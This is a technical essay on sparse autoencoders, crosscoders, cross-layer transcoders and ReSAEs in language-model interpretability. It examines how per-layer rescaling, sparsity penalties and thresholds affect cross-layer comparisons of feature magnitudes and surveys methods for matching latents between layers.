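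The multi-layer SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as SAEs trained on single layers. Over many tokens, most latents were active at several layers, but on any one prompt a latent was often active at only one. Differences in norm between layers can't explain this, because standardisation had removed them. The direction that represents a feature probably changes with depth, and a latent with only one decoder direction can't match the feature's direction at every layer.

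### Crosscoders

A crosscoder lets the direction change. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, give each latent a separate encoder row and decoder column at every layer, but only one activation per token:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l W^l_{\mathrm{enc}}\, x_l + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_l = W^l_{\mathrm{dec}}\, f + b^l_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

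Write $d_i^l$ for latent $i$'s decoder column at layer $l$. The loss is

$$\sum_l \|x_l - \hat{x}_l\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_l \|d_i^l\|$$

The latent's feature magnitude at layer $l$ is $f_i \|d_i^l\|$. Since $f_i$ is the same at every layer, all differences in magnitude between layers come from the decoder norms.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all the residual-stream layers of an 18-layer model. They first normalised each layer separately so that each would contribute comparably to the loss. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder reached a much lower loss than 18 separate SAEs, which suggests that many features recur across layers. But at large compute budgets, it needed about twice as much computation as the SAEs to reach a given loss.

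McDougall and colleagues also rescaled each layer separately for the multi-layer models in Gemma Scope 2. They did this because it made training more stable, especially when they initialised a multi-layer model from SAEs already trained on single layers. Those SAEs were trained on inputs with a mean squared norm of 1. Suppose two layers have norms of 20 and 98, and a crosscoder divides both by their joint RMS norm, which is about 71. The shallow layer's vectors would then be 3.5 times shorter than those its SAE was trained on, and the deep layer's 1.4 times longer, so the learned thresholds and biases would no longer fit.

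McDougall and colleagues' crosscoders cover four layers of each Gemma 3 model, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of its depth. Each latent reads from one layer and writes to that layer and any later ones in the set. To avoid starting with several copies of one concept, they chose latents from the earliest SAE first, then ruled out the most similar latents in later SAEs.

### Reading a profile of decoder norms

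Researchers often plot a latent's decoder norms across layers and treat the peak as the layer where the feature is strongest. Lindsey and colleagues did this for 50 random latents, scaling each profile to a maximum of 1. Most profiles peaked at one layer and declined on either side, often gradually.

The shape of such a profile depends on the scale constants. If a latent adds a vector of length $r_l$ to the raw activation at layer $l$ when its activation is 1, its decoder norm in training units is $r_l / C_l$. Take a crosscoder on two layers with typical norms of 20 and 98, and a latent that adds vectors of length 10 and 24.5:

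| C, shallow | C, deep | Decoder norm, shallow | Decoder norm, deep | Profile (shallow, deep) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (raw) | 1 (raw) | 10 | 24.5 | 0.41, 1 |
| 20 | 98 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1, 0.50 |
| 37 | 98 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 1, 0.93 |
| 195 | 98 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.21, 1 |

In raw units, the latent peaks at the deep layer. After rescaling by the typical norms, it peaks at the shallow layer, where it makes up half of a typical vector, compared with a quarter at the deep layer. In the last two rows, which use DeepMind's convention, one outlier per 1,024 tokens, with 50 or 310 times the usual norm, inflates the shallow layer's constant. The larger outlier moves the peak back to the deep layer, although the feature itself is unchanged. This could happen in practice if the deep layer came after the point where the model cancels the outlier.

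(The table assumes that training finds the same latent each time. Changing a constant also changes that layer's weight in the loss, so a real crosscoder might learn something different.)

Norm growth may therefore explain some of the fading in decoder norms that Lindsey and colleagues saw in later layers, since a vector that the model carries forward unchanged shrinks relative to the residual stream. It can't explain all of the fading, because decoder norms also fade towards earlier layers, and Lindsey and colleagues found that most decoder directions change substantially with depth.

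Folding the scaling constants into the weights also changes the profile. Because each layer has its own constant, one can't move a single factor into the activations and has to divide each layer's encoder matrix by $C_l$ and multiply its decoder matrix by $C_l$. This puts the profile in raw units. Gemma Scope 2's multi-layer models have their scaling folded in after training, so their profiles aren't directly comparable with those of Lindsey and colleagues.

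The penalty can also distort a profile. For an isolated latent, the sum of decoder norms in the loss above subtracts λ/2 from the magnitude at every layer. If the true rescaled magnitudes are 0.5 and 0.25, as in the second row, λ = 0.2 reduces them to 0.4 and 0.15, so the deep layer's magnitude falls from 50% to 38% of the peak. With λ = 0.5, the latent disappears from the deep layer.

Lindsey and colleagues mention an alternative that penalises the norm of all the decoder columns joined into one vector:

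$$\lambda \sum_i f_i \sqrt{\sum_l \|d_i^l\|^2}$$

Penalizing the L2 norm of a latent's per-layer decoder norms, rather than their sum, shrinks an isolated latent by the same fraction at every layer, so its relative decoder norms stay the same. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* reports that this penalty also gives a better tradeoff between error and the total number of active latents. However, the paper uses the sum in its experiments, and recommends the L2 norm only when finding layer-specific features and comparing losses with those of ordinary SAEs don't matter.

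Even with well-chosen constants, a decoder norm shows only how much a latent writes to a layer. *fmxcoders* (Demou, Koromilas et al., 2026) also measured how much a latent's activation depends on each layer, by setting that layer's input to zero. For each measure, the paper summed the values over eight layers and divided by the largest, which gives 1 if only one layer has a nonzero value and 8 if all layers have the same value. For crosscoders on Pythia-410M, the average was above 7 for decoder norms but only about 2 for dependence.

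Differences in scale between layers may have contributed to this gap. Demou and colleagues take an unweighted average of the layers' squared errors, and they don't mention rescaling each layer in their implementation details. Layers with longer vectors could then dominate the sum in the encoder. The effect on the decoder figure should be small, since norm growth of 4.5% per layer would lower it only from 8 to 6.9.

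Their conclusion that standard crosscoders mostly fail to learn cross-layer features is stronger than the measurements support. If the residual stream carries a feature through eight layers, a latent can detect it at one layer and still correctly reconstruct it at all eight. McDougall and colleagues designed their crosscoders to read from a single layer.

Demou and colleagues' own remedy also gives mixed evidence. It ties each latent's weights together across layers and, in one version, randomly hides layers during training. On Pythia-410M, they tested how well a single latent could identify a labelled class:

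| Dictionary | Average F1 score |
|---|---|
| Standard crosscoder | 47.4 |
| Separate SAEs | 65.0 |
| Tied weights | 74.3 |
| Tied weights, layers hidden 5% of the time | 68.1 |

Hiding layers roughly doubled the dependence figure but lowered the F1 score, so the improvement over the standard crosscoder must come mainly from tying the weights. The decoder norms still don't reliably show where a latent gets its information. For example, one latent that detected digits had a decoder figure of 5.8 and a dependence figure of 1.0.

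### Cross-layer transcoders

A cross-layer transcoder predicts what the MLPs add to the residual stream. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The researchers trained such transcoders on an 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku to trace the steps behind a model's answer.

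The reconstruction loss adds the squared errors of all the MLP outputs, so the relevant norms are those of the outputs and not those of the residual stream. The sparsity penalty is

$$\lambda \sum_i \tanh\big(c\,\|d_i\|\,f_i\big)$$

where $d_i$ joins all of latent $i$'s decoder columns into one vector. If a latent writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, this joint vector has length 2, whereas the four lengths add up to 4.

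With the joint norm, one latent can write to many layers with little added sparsity penalty. This may be a problem because a transcoder can then represent a multi-step computation as a set of direct effects. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this happening in a toy model whose true circuit is known, and a longer account of the work argues that widely used sparsity penalties can encourage it.

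One practitioner tried the sum of per-layer norms instead while training cross-layer transcoders for Qwen 3. The spread of L0 between layers hardly changed, but the range of decoder norms, and so of feature magnitudes, widened, which made the constant $c$ inside the tanh harder to choose. The practitioner suggested that a separate penalty on decoder norms might help. This is a single informal observation published without figures, so it is weak evidence about other models or setups.

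The tanh could explain why L0 hardly changed. With $c$ = 4, as in Anthropic's SAE setup, the penalty on the example latent is almost exactly λ under either norm, because tanh(8) and tanh(16) are both very close to 1. The choice of norm matters more for faint latents. For a latent that writes 0.05 to each of four layers, the penalty is 0.38λ with the joint norm and 0.66λ with the sum. A wider range of magnitudes would make calibration harder because a single $c$ has to separate faint latents from strong ones at every layer.

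### Removing what earlier layers predict

Much of a layer's activation is information carried forward from earlier layers, so SAEs trained separately learn some of the same things repeatedly. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, remove this overlap before training. They select a few layers and fit a linear map with an offset that predicts each selected layer's activation from the previous one. The SAE trains on what the prediction misses, divided by its root-mean-square size:

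$$r_{m+1} = h_{m+1} - (A_m h_m + c_m), \qquad z_{m+1} = \frac{r_{m+1}}{\sigma_{m+1}}, \qquad \sigma_{m+1} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|r_{m+1}\|^2}{n}}$$

The first selected layer has no predecessor, so Poduval and colleagues subtract its mean instead. They rescale the remainders because their norms differ across layers. Each layer still has its own SAE and its own loss, so a layer with long vectors can't dominate the training of the others. They reconstruct an activation by undoing the rescaling and adding back the prediction from the previous layer's reconstruction.

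They compared these "ReSAEs" with ordinary SAEs on raw activations. All had 65,536 latents and used BatchTopK. For Pythia-1.4B they chose layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 and varied the number of active latents, $k$, from 40 to 320. For Gemma 2 9B they fixed $k$ at 160 and spaced the layers 4, 6 or 8 apart.

| Measure | Raw SAEs | ReSAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: variance explained, all values of k | 82.3–90.2% | 78.0–86.4% |
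| Pythia: similarity of closest decoder columns, k = 80 | 0.222 | 0.189 |
| Pythia: probing accuracy with five latents, k = 40 | 84.9% | 87.9% |
| Pythia: removing a spurious cue, k = 160 | −0.013 | −0.124 |
| Gemma: probing accuracy with one latent, layers 4 apart | 78.6% | 84.0% |
| Gemma: rise in prediction loss, all spacings | 1.59–2.37 | 0.74–1.09 |

For the last row, Poduval and colleagues replaced the activations at all selected layers in one run, so each SAE received inputs already altered by earlier replacements. ReSAEs did about half as much damage to Gemma's predictions. On Pythia, they explained less of the variance, and they did less damage only at $k$ = 160 and 320. They were usually worse at removing a spurious cue, which researchers test by switching off latents tied to a misleading attribute and checking whether a classifier improves.

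The comparison gives ReSAEs an advantage in active latents. Each reconstruction includes the prediction from the layer before, so the fourth selected layer draws on the active latents of all four SAEs, about $4k$ in total, compared with $k$ for a raw SAE. The experiments also don't isolate the effect of rescaling, because the ReSAEs differ from the baseline in both training target and scale.

ReSAE magnitudes are relative to the remainder, the part of a layer's activations that the prediction from the earlier layer doesn't explain. If the prediction explained 75% of a layer's variance, the remainder would have half the RMS size of the centred activations, so a latent that added a vector 10% as long as those activations would be 20% as long as the remainder. A feature that the model carries forward predictably may have no active latent at the later layer. One can still follow it by applying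 the fitted map to its decoder column from the earlier layer, which gives a vector of length $\sigma_m \|A_m d_i\|$ per unit of activation, in the model's units.

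## When feature magnitudes can be compared across layers

A crosscoder latent has a decoder column at every layer it covers, but most published SAEs cover only one layer each. Following a feature through the model with these SAEs requires comparing magnitudes from separately trained dictionaries. There are at least four kinds of magnitude, and whether two values are comparable depends on which kind they are.

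### Four measures of size

Let $v_i = f_i(x)\,d_i$ be the vector that latent $i$ adds at one token, in the model's own units. Let $N_l$ be the typical norm of ordinary tokens at layer $l$, and $\mathcal{L}(x)$ the model's prediction loss when the residual vector at that token is $x$. The four measures are:

$$\text{raw length} = \|v_i\|$$

$$\text{layer share} = \frac{\|v_i\|}{N_l}$$

$$\text{token share} = \frac{\|v_i\|}{\|x\|}$$

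$$\text{output effect} = \mathcal{L}(x - v_i) - \mathcal{L}(x)$$

Raw lengths can be compared across layers when you are measuring vectors' direct contributions to the output. If later layers don't change two vectors, the final normalisation divides both by the same number. A vector of length 10 from layer 5 therefore contributes as much to the output as one of length 10 in the same direction from layer 41.

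With all gains at 1, RMSNorm multiplies the whole vector by $\sqrt{n}/\|x\|$, so the latent's contribution enters the next sublayer with a length of $\sqrt{n}$ times its token share. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) uses a similar ratio for whole layers, dividing the length of each layer's update by the norm of the stream it received. By this measure, the first few and final layers contribute much more than those in between.

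The layer share uses one typical norm for all tokens, which is convenient for averages. How close it is to the token share depends on the model. Take a last prompt token whose norm is one standard deviation above the mean. Going by the spreads that Aparin and Gaintseva measured, its token share would be 93% of its layer share in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but only 65% in Gemma-2-9B-it. (Shares don't add up to 100%. Two latents at right angles with token shares of 60% and 80% make up a full vector.)

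How much a feature affects the model's output depends on its direction as well as its length. Jack Lindsey at Anthropic tested this with an SAE on the residual stream of a four-layer model, zeroing or doubling latents' activations and measuring the rise in the model's loss. The preliminary results suggest that changes along feature directions affect the loss more than other changes of similar size would by chance.

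Measuring the output effect exactly takes an extra run of the model for each latent. Lieberum and colleagues use a linear estimate that takes less compute. It multiplies a latent's activation by the dot product of the latent's decoder column and the gradient of a chosen output (in their case, the centred score of the correct next token). Dividing a layer's activations by $C$ makes the latent's vector $C$ times shorter and the gradient $C$ times larger, so the estimate stays the same. Output effects are therefore on the same scale at every layer.

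*What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* (2026) uses a similar approximation for removing a whole layer's update. The same reasoning for one latent after layer $l$, in a model with $L$ layers, gives

$$\mathcal{L}(x - v_i) - \mathcal{L}(x) \approx -\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_L} \cdot (I + J_L) \cdots (I + J_{l+1})\, v_i$$

Each $I$ carries the vector forward unchanged, and each $J_j$ describes how layer $j$'s update responds to a small change in its input. For given weights, the normalisation makes $J_j$ smaller when the residual stream has a larger norm, so a vector's effect on the output depends on its size relative to the stream. A vector at an early layer also passes through more of these factors. This doesn't necessarily make early layers more important, but in the paper's transformers, removing early layers did the most damage.

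### A carried feature and an amplified one

Suppose a typical residual vector in GPT2-XL has a norm of 50 at layer 5 and 245 at layer 41 (invented figures with the measured ratio of 4.9). Two features start with a raw norm of 10. The model leaves one unchanged and amplifies the other at the same rate as the stream. Normalised vectors have a norm of 40, the square root of GPT2-XL's 1,600 coordinates.

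| | Layer 5 | Layer 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Carried feature, raw length | 10 | 10 |
| Carried feature, share of typical norm | 20% | 4.1% |
| Carried feature, length after normalisation | 8 | 1.6 |
| Amplified feature, raw length | 10 | 49 |
| Amplified feature, share of typical norm | 20% | 20% |
| Amplified feature, length after normalisation | 8 | 8 |

In a plot of raw lengths, the carried feature would stay constant and the amplified one would grow. In a plot of shares, the carried feature would fade to about a fifth and the amplified one would hold steady. Both plots are correct. The amplified feature's raw length grows because some layers between 5 and 41 wrote more of it, and its constant share means that later sublayers receive it as strongly as earlier ones did.

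To keep the amplified feature's share of the residual stream constant, the model has to add about 0.45 to the feature just after layer 5 and about 2.1 just before layer 41. Figliolia and Millidge similarly note that whole updates have to get larger with depth to rotate the residual stream by the same angle.

This table doesn't show how much the carried feature affects the output. The vector is the same at layers 5 and 41, but removing it at layer 5 changes the input to every later layer, while removing it at layer 41 affects only the last few.

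### How much later layers use early outputs

The carried feature's falling share might suggest that later layers stop using it. Turner proposed testing this for whole layers by finding what he called the effective layer horizon. This is the smallest number $k$ for which each layer can work from the outputs of only the last $k$ layers without a qualitative change in the model's behaviour. Joseph Miller then enforced different horizons and measured the model's loss.

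GPT-2 small seemed too small to have such a horizon. In GPT2-XL, the loss was nearly 9 with the shortest horizons and fell smoothly towards its normal value of 3.14 as the horizon grew, with the steepest drop between 10 and 25 layers. At 4.5% growth per layer, an output carried along unchanged loses about 36% of its relative size after 10 layers and 67% after 25. Outputs evidently still matter after that many layers, so a feature's shrinking relative size is poor evidence that the model has stopped using it.

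The results are weaker evidence about older outputs. A horizon of 25 leaves the first 25 layers unrestricted, so the loss would probably change less at long horizons even if old outputs remained important. One could restrict only the layers from 20 onwards and test horizons up to 20, but that would give no information about the earlier layers.

Short horizons also remove the extreme values that early layers write at the first token. LLaMA2-13B fails badly without these values. If GPT2-XL does too, some of the damage comes from losing them rather than from losing ordinary features. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a more selective design, which removes one earlier layer's contribution from the input of one later layer.

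A latent can affect the output even if later layers make little use of it. When Csordás and colleagues skipped layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, the later layers' computations and the predictions for future tokens changed little, but the prediction at the current token changed substantially. For latents in these layers, raw length may be more informative than share of the residual norm, since much of their effect seems to go directly to the output.

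### What a stored activation measures

The table assumes unit-norm decoder columns. "Lost" means that no later calculation on the saved activations can bring it back.

| Practice | What the stored activation measures | How to get the raw length | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rescaling | Raw length | Use as it is | With a shared λ, weak features at layers with small norms |
| One constant, not folded | Raw length divided by C | Multiply by that layer's C | Nothing if C is known |
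| One constant, folded | Raw length | Use as it is | Nothing |
| Per-token normalisation | Token share, or √n times it | Multiply by the token's norm (and divide by √n if needed) | Raw length, if nobody saved the norms or the text |
| BOS included in C | Raw length divided by an inflated C | Multiply by the same inflated C | Weak features on ordinary tokens |
| Unequal λ or L0 | Depends on the scaling | Convert as for that scaling | Features below the higher cut-off |

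Dividing a raw length by the typical norm of ordinary tokens at that layer gives the layer share. Multiplying by $C$ recovers the raw length even when $C$ is inflated, but dividing by an inflated $C$ gives the wrong layer share.

Without folding, feature activations on DeepMind's scale are approximately fractions of the layer's typical norm, and those on Anthropic's scale are about $\sqrt{n}$ times those fractions. Folding turns both into raw lengths. Gemma Scope is easy to misread because its SAEs were trained on rescaled activations but published with $C$ folded in, so their feature activations are raw lengths and can't be compared directly across layers. By Hollowell's mean norms for Gemma 2 27B, a feature activation of 100 would be 3.0% of the typical norm at layer 12 and 0.5% at layer 31.

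### What conversion can't restore

Converting units multiplies every activation at a layer, or every activation on a token, by the same number. It therefore can't undo L1 shrinkage, which shrinks weak features by a larger fraction, or recover latents that the penalty set to zero.

Together, these effects can be large, as in Anthropic's three residual-stream SAEs for a four-layer model, which differ only in λ. The last column here is the total activation divided by L0:

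| λ | L0 | Total activation per token | Average per active latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6 | 30.4 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 8.7 | 12.5 | 1.44 |

A stronger penalty should shrink each activation more, but the average nearly quadrupled, presumably because the weak activations dropped out. If these SAEs had come from different layers, someone could easily have mistaken the difference for an effect of depth.

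Thresholds cause a similar problem for a single feature. Suppose the SAE at every layer of GPT2-XL drops features below 7% of the typical norm. The carried feature starts at 20% and falls below 7% after about 24 layers, so its latent would stop activating around layer 29 even though the vector still has its full length of 10. At layer 41, the cut-off is a raw length of about 17, so an activation of zero only means that the feature is shorter than that. With JumpReLU SAEs, a comparison should check the thresholds of both latents.

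A third obstacle is feature splitting. Lieberum and colleagues describe signs that one latent in a narrow SAE can become several specialised latents in a wider one, and the same could happen between layers. Suppose one latent represents a feature of length 10 at layer 5, but two latents share it equally at layer 10. If their decoder columns have a cosine similarity of 0.8, each has a magnitude of

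$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{2 + 2 \times 0.8}} \approx 5.3$$

When a feature of magnitude 10 is split between two latents that are active together, tracking only one makes the feature seem to have halved, and adding their magnitudes gives 10.5. Adding their vectors and measuring the length of the sum gives the correct 10, but this requires knowing which latents belong together. If the two latents instead divide the feature by context, each has magnitude 10 in its own contexts and zero elsewhere, so averaging either one over all tokens makes the feature look weaker.

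Reusing one SAE at several layers keeps the latents the same but doesn't work well. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) applies a layer 8 SAE for GPT-2 small unchanged to neighbouring layers. The FVU rose from 0.14 at layer 8 to 0.25 at layer 9 and 1.38 at layer 10. One latent that was active on 1–3% of tokens at layer 8 was active on 84–99% at layer 10. Larger input norms may explain part of this, since the SAE's biases were trained for layer 8, but the experiment didn't include rescaled inputs to test this.

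### Matching latents between layers

Before comparing magnitudes across layers, one has to decide which latents represent the same feature. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) introduced SAE Match, which pairs each latent at one layer with exactly one latent at another. It uses only the SAEs' weights and chooses the pairing that minimizes the total squared difference between the weights of paired latents.

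They first move each JumpReLU threshold into the weights. They call this folding too, but it is different from folding in the scale constant. If latent $i$ has encoder row $w_i$ and encoder bias $b_i$, the new parameters are

$$d_i' = \theta_i\, d_i, \qquad w_i' = \frac{w_i}{\theta_i}, \qquad b_i' = \frac{b_i}{\theta_i}, \qquad \theta_i' = 1$$

The SAE's output doesn't change, but an activation of 2 now means twice that latent's threshold. In the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, the average threshold grew with depth, as did the residual norm. Some of this growth is expected, because folding in the scale constant multiplies every threshold by $C$.

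Balagansky and colleagues argue that thresholds improve matching because they account for differences in norm between layers. For the decoder columns, this can't be the whole explanation. The squared difference between two columns is

$$\|\theta_a d_a - \theta_b d_b\|^2 = \theta_a^2 + \theta_b^2 - 2\,\theta_a \theta_b \cos(d_a, d_b)$$

A one-to-one pairing uses every latent once, so the sum of the squared thresholds is the same for every pairing. If all thresholds at one layer became 4.9 times larger, every cosine term would grow by the same factor and the best pairing would not change. Any benefit must come from differences between thresholds within a layer, or from the changed balance between encoder and decoder. Thresholds above 1 reduce the influence of the encoder rows, and matching on the encoder alone worked poorly.

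Using the thresholds improved the matches. Paired latents were active together more often, and they received more favourable labels from a language model that compared their automatically generated descriptions and labelled each pair "same", "maybe" or "different". The paper also reports a lower squared error, but this is weaker evidence because the error is measured on the threshold-adjusted weights, and the adjusted method minimises that same error.

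Similarity declined gradually from layers 10, 12 and 20 but remained significant for about five layers. Over five layers, the choice between raw length and share matters less than in the 36-layer example, because the norm grows by a factor of about 1.2 at GPT2-XL's rate of 4.5% per layer, and about 1.6 at 10% per layer, as in parts of Gemma 2 27B.

Before layer 10, almost no pairs were labelled "same". Balagansky and colleagues mainly blame unequal sparsity, since L0 ranged from 59 to 141 over the first five layers. Choosing SAEs with more similar L0 values improved how well matched latents reconstructed the next layer. But L0 varied only from 68 to 77 between layers 5 and 10, so the poor matches there must have another cause. Balagansky and colleagues also suggest that early latents may respond to several unrelated things, which would make their descriptions hard to compare.

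A one-to-one matching method gives every latent a partner, even if nothing at the other layer resembles it. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a related problem for SAEs from different training runs, where encoder and decoder matching can agree on a partner even when the two latents are not closely aligned. Each pair's similarity is therefore worth checking before comparing magnitudes.

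In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) dropped the one-to-one rule and matched each latent to the one whose decoder column has the highest cosine similarity, a measure that ignores scale. They compare a residual-stream latent with latents from the previous layer's residual stream and from the current layer's attention and MLP outputs. If only the previous residual stream has a close match, the model probably carried the feature along. If a sublayer output also has a close match, that sublayer probably processed the feature, possibly by amplifying it. Comparing the feature's raw length before and after the layer would test for amplification.

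Removing the best match from the model's activations often switched off the later latent, and was much more effective than removing one of the five closest matches at random. These matches therefore capture some causal relationships.

Another approach is to correlate latents' activations across layers. This needs no unit conversion, because correlation doesn't change if all of a latent's activations are multiplied by a constant. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) did this for GPT-2 small over 10 million tokens in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*. They traced a latent for the word "panic" from layer 0 to layer 5, with correlations of at least 0.96 at each step. But more than half of the latents at each layer had no counterpart in the next with a correlation of 0.95 or higher, and that share rose to 80% in later layers. Latents without a close counterpart didn't seem to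 be hidden in the next SAE's reconstruction error. Balcells and colleagues suggest that the features may have split or merged.

Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, represent each latent by the tokens on which it is most active, weighted by activation. The weights add up to 1, so the scale of the activations cancels. They then compare the model's activations on the two sets of tokens, all taken from the same layer. A language model judged how many of 100 sampled pairs had similar meanings:

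| Model and layers | Cao and colleagues | Cosine matching | SAE Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | 68.2% | 66.2% | 55.6% |
| GPT-2, 5 and 11 | 23.2% | 20.0% | 22.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 13 | 58.6% | 20.4% | 17.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 25 | 33.6% | 10.0% | 6.6% |

The new method's large gains are on Gemma, where the SAEs were trained on MLP outputs. Each MLP writes its own update, so there is less reason to expect the same direction at both layers. On GPT-2's residual stream, which carries vectors forward, the new method was only slightly better than the best older one. Cao and colleagues describe their SAE Match baseline only as the distance between decoder vectors, so it may not have included the thresholds.

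Matching similar latents still misses many of the ways one feature affects another. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of latents in Pythia-160M, one from the layer 7 residual stream and one from the layer 8 MLP output, that together predict a latent in the layer 8 residual stream. They removed the MLP latent's contribution and counted an effect as strong if the target's activation changed by at least two standard deviations. In 88.0% of the 38,125 strong cases, both source latents had a decoder cosine similarity below 0.7 with the target. In a partial check on Gemma 3 4B, the figure was 53.6%.

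Droste and colleagues measured changes in standard deviations because activations aren't naturally comparable between latents. This prevents latents with large activations from dominating, but it favours latents that rarely activate. If a latent has activation 1 on 1% of tokens and zero on the rest, its standard deviation is about 0.1, so switching it off is a change of ten standard deviations. If it had activation 1 on half of all tokens instead, switching it off would be a change of only two.
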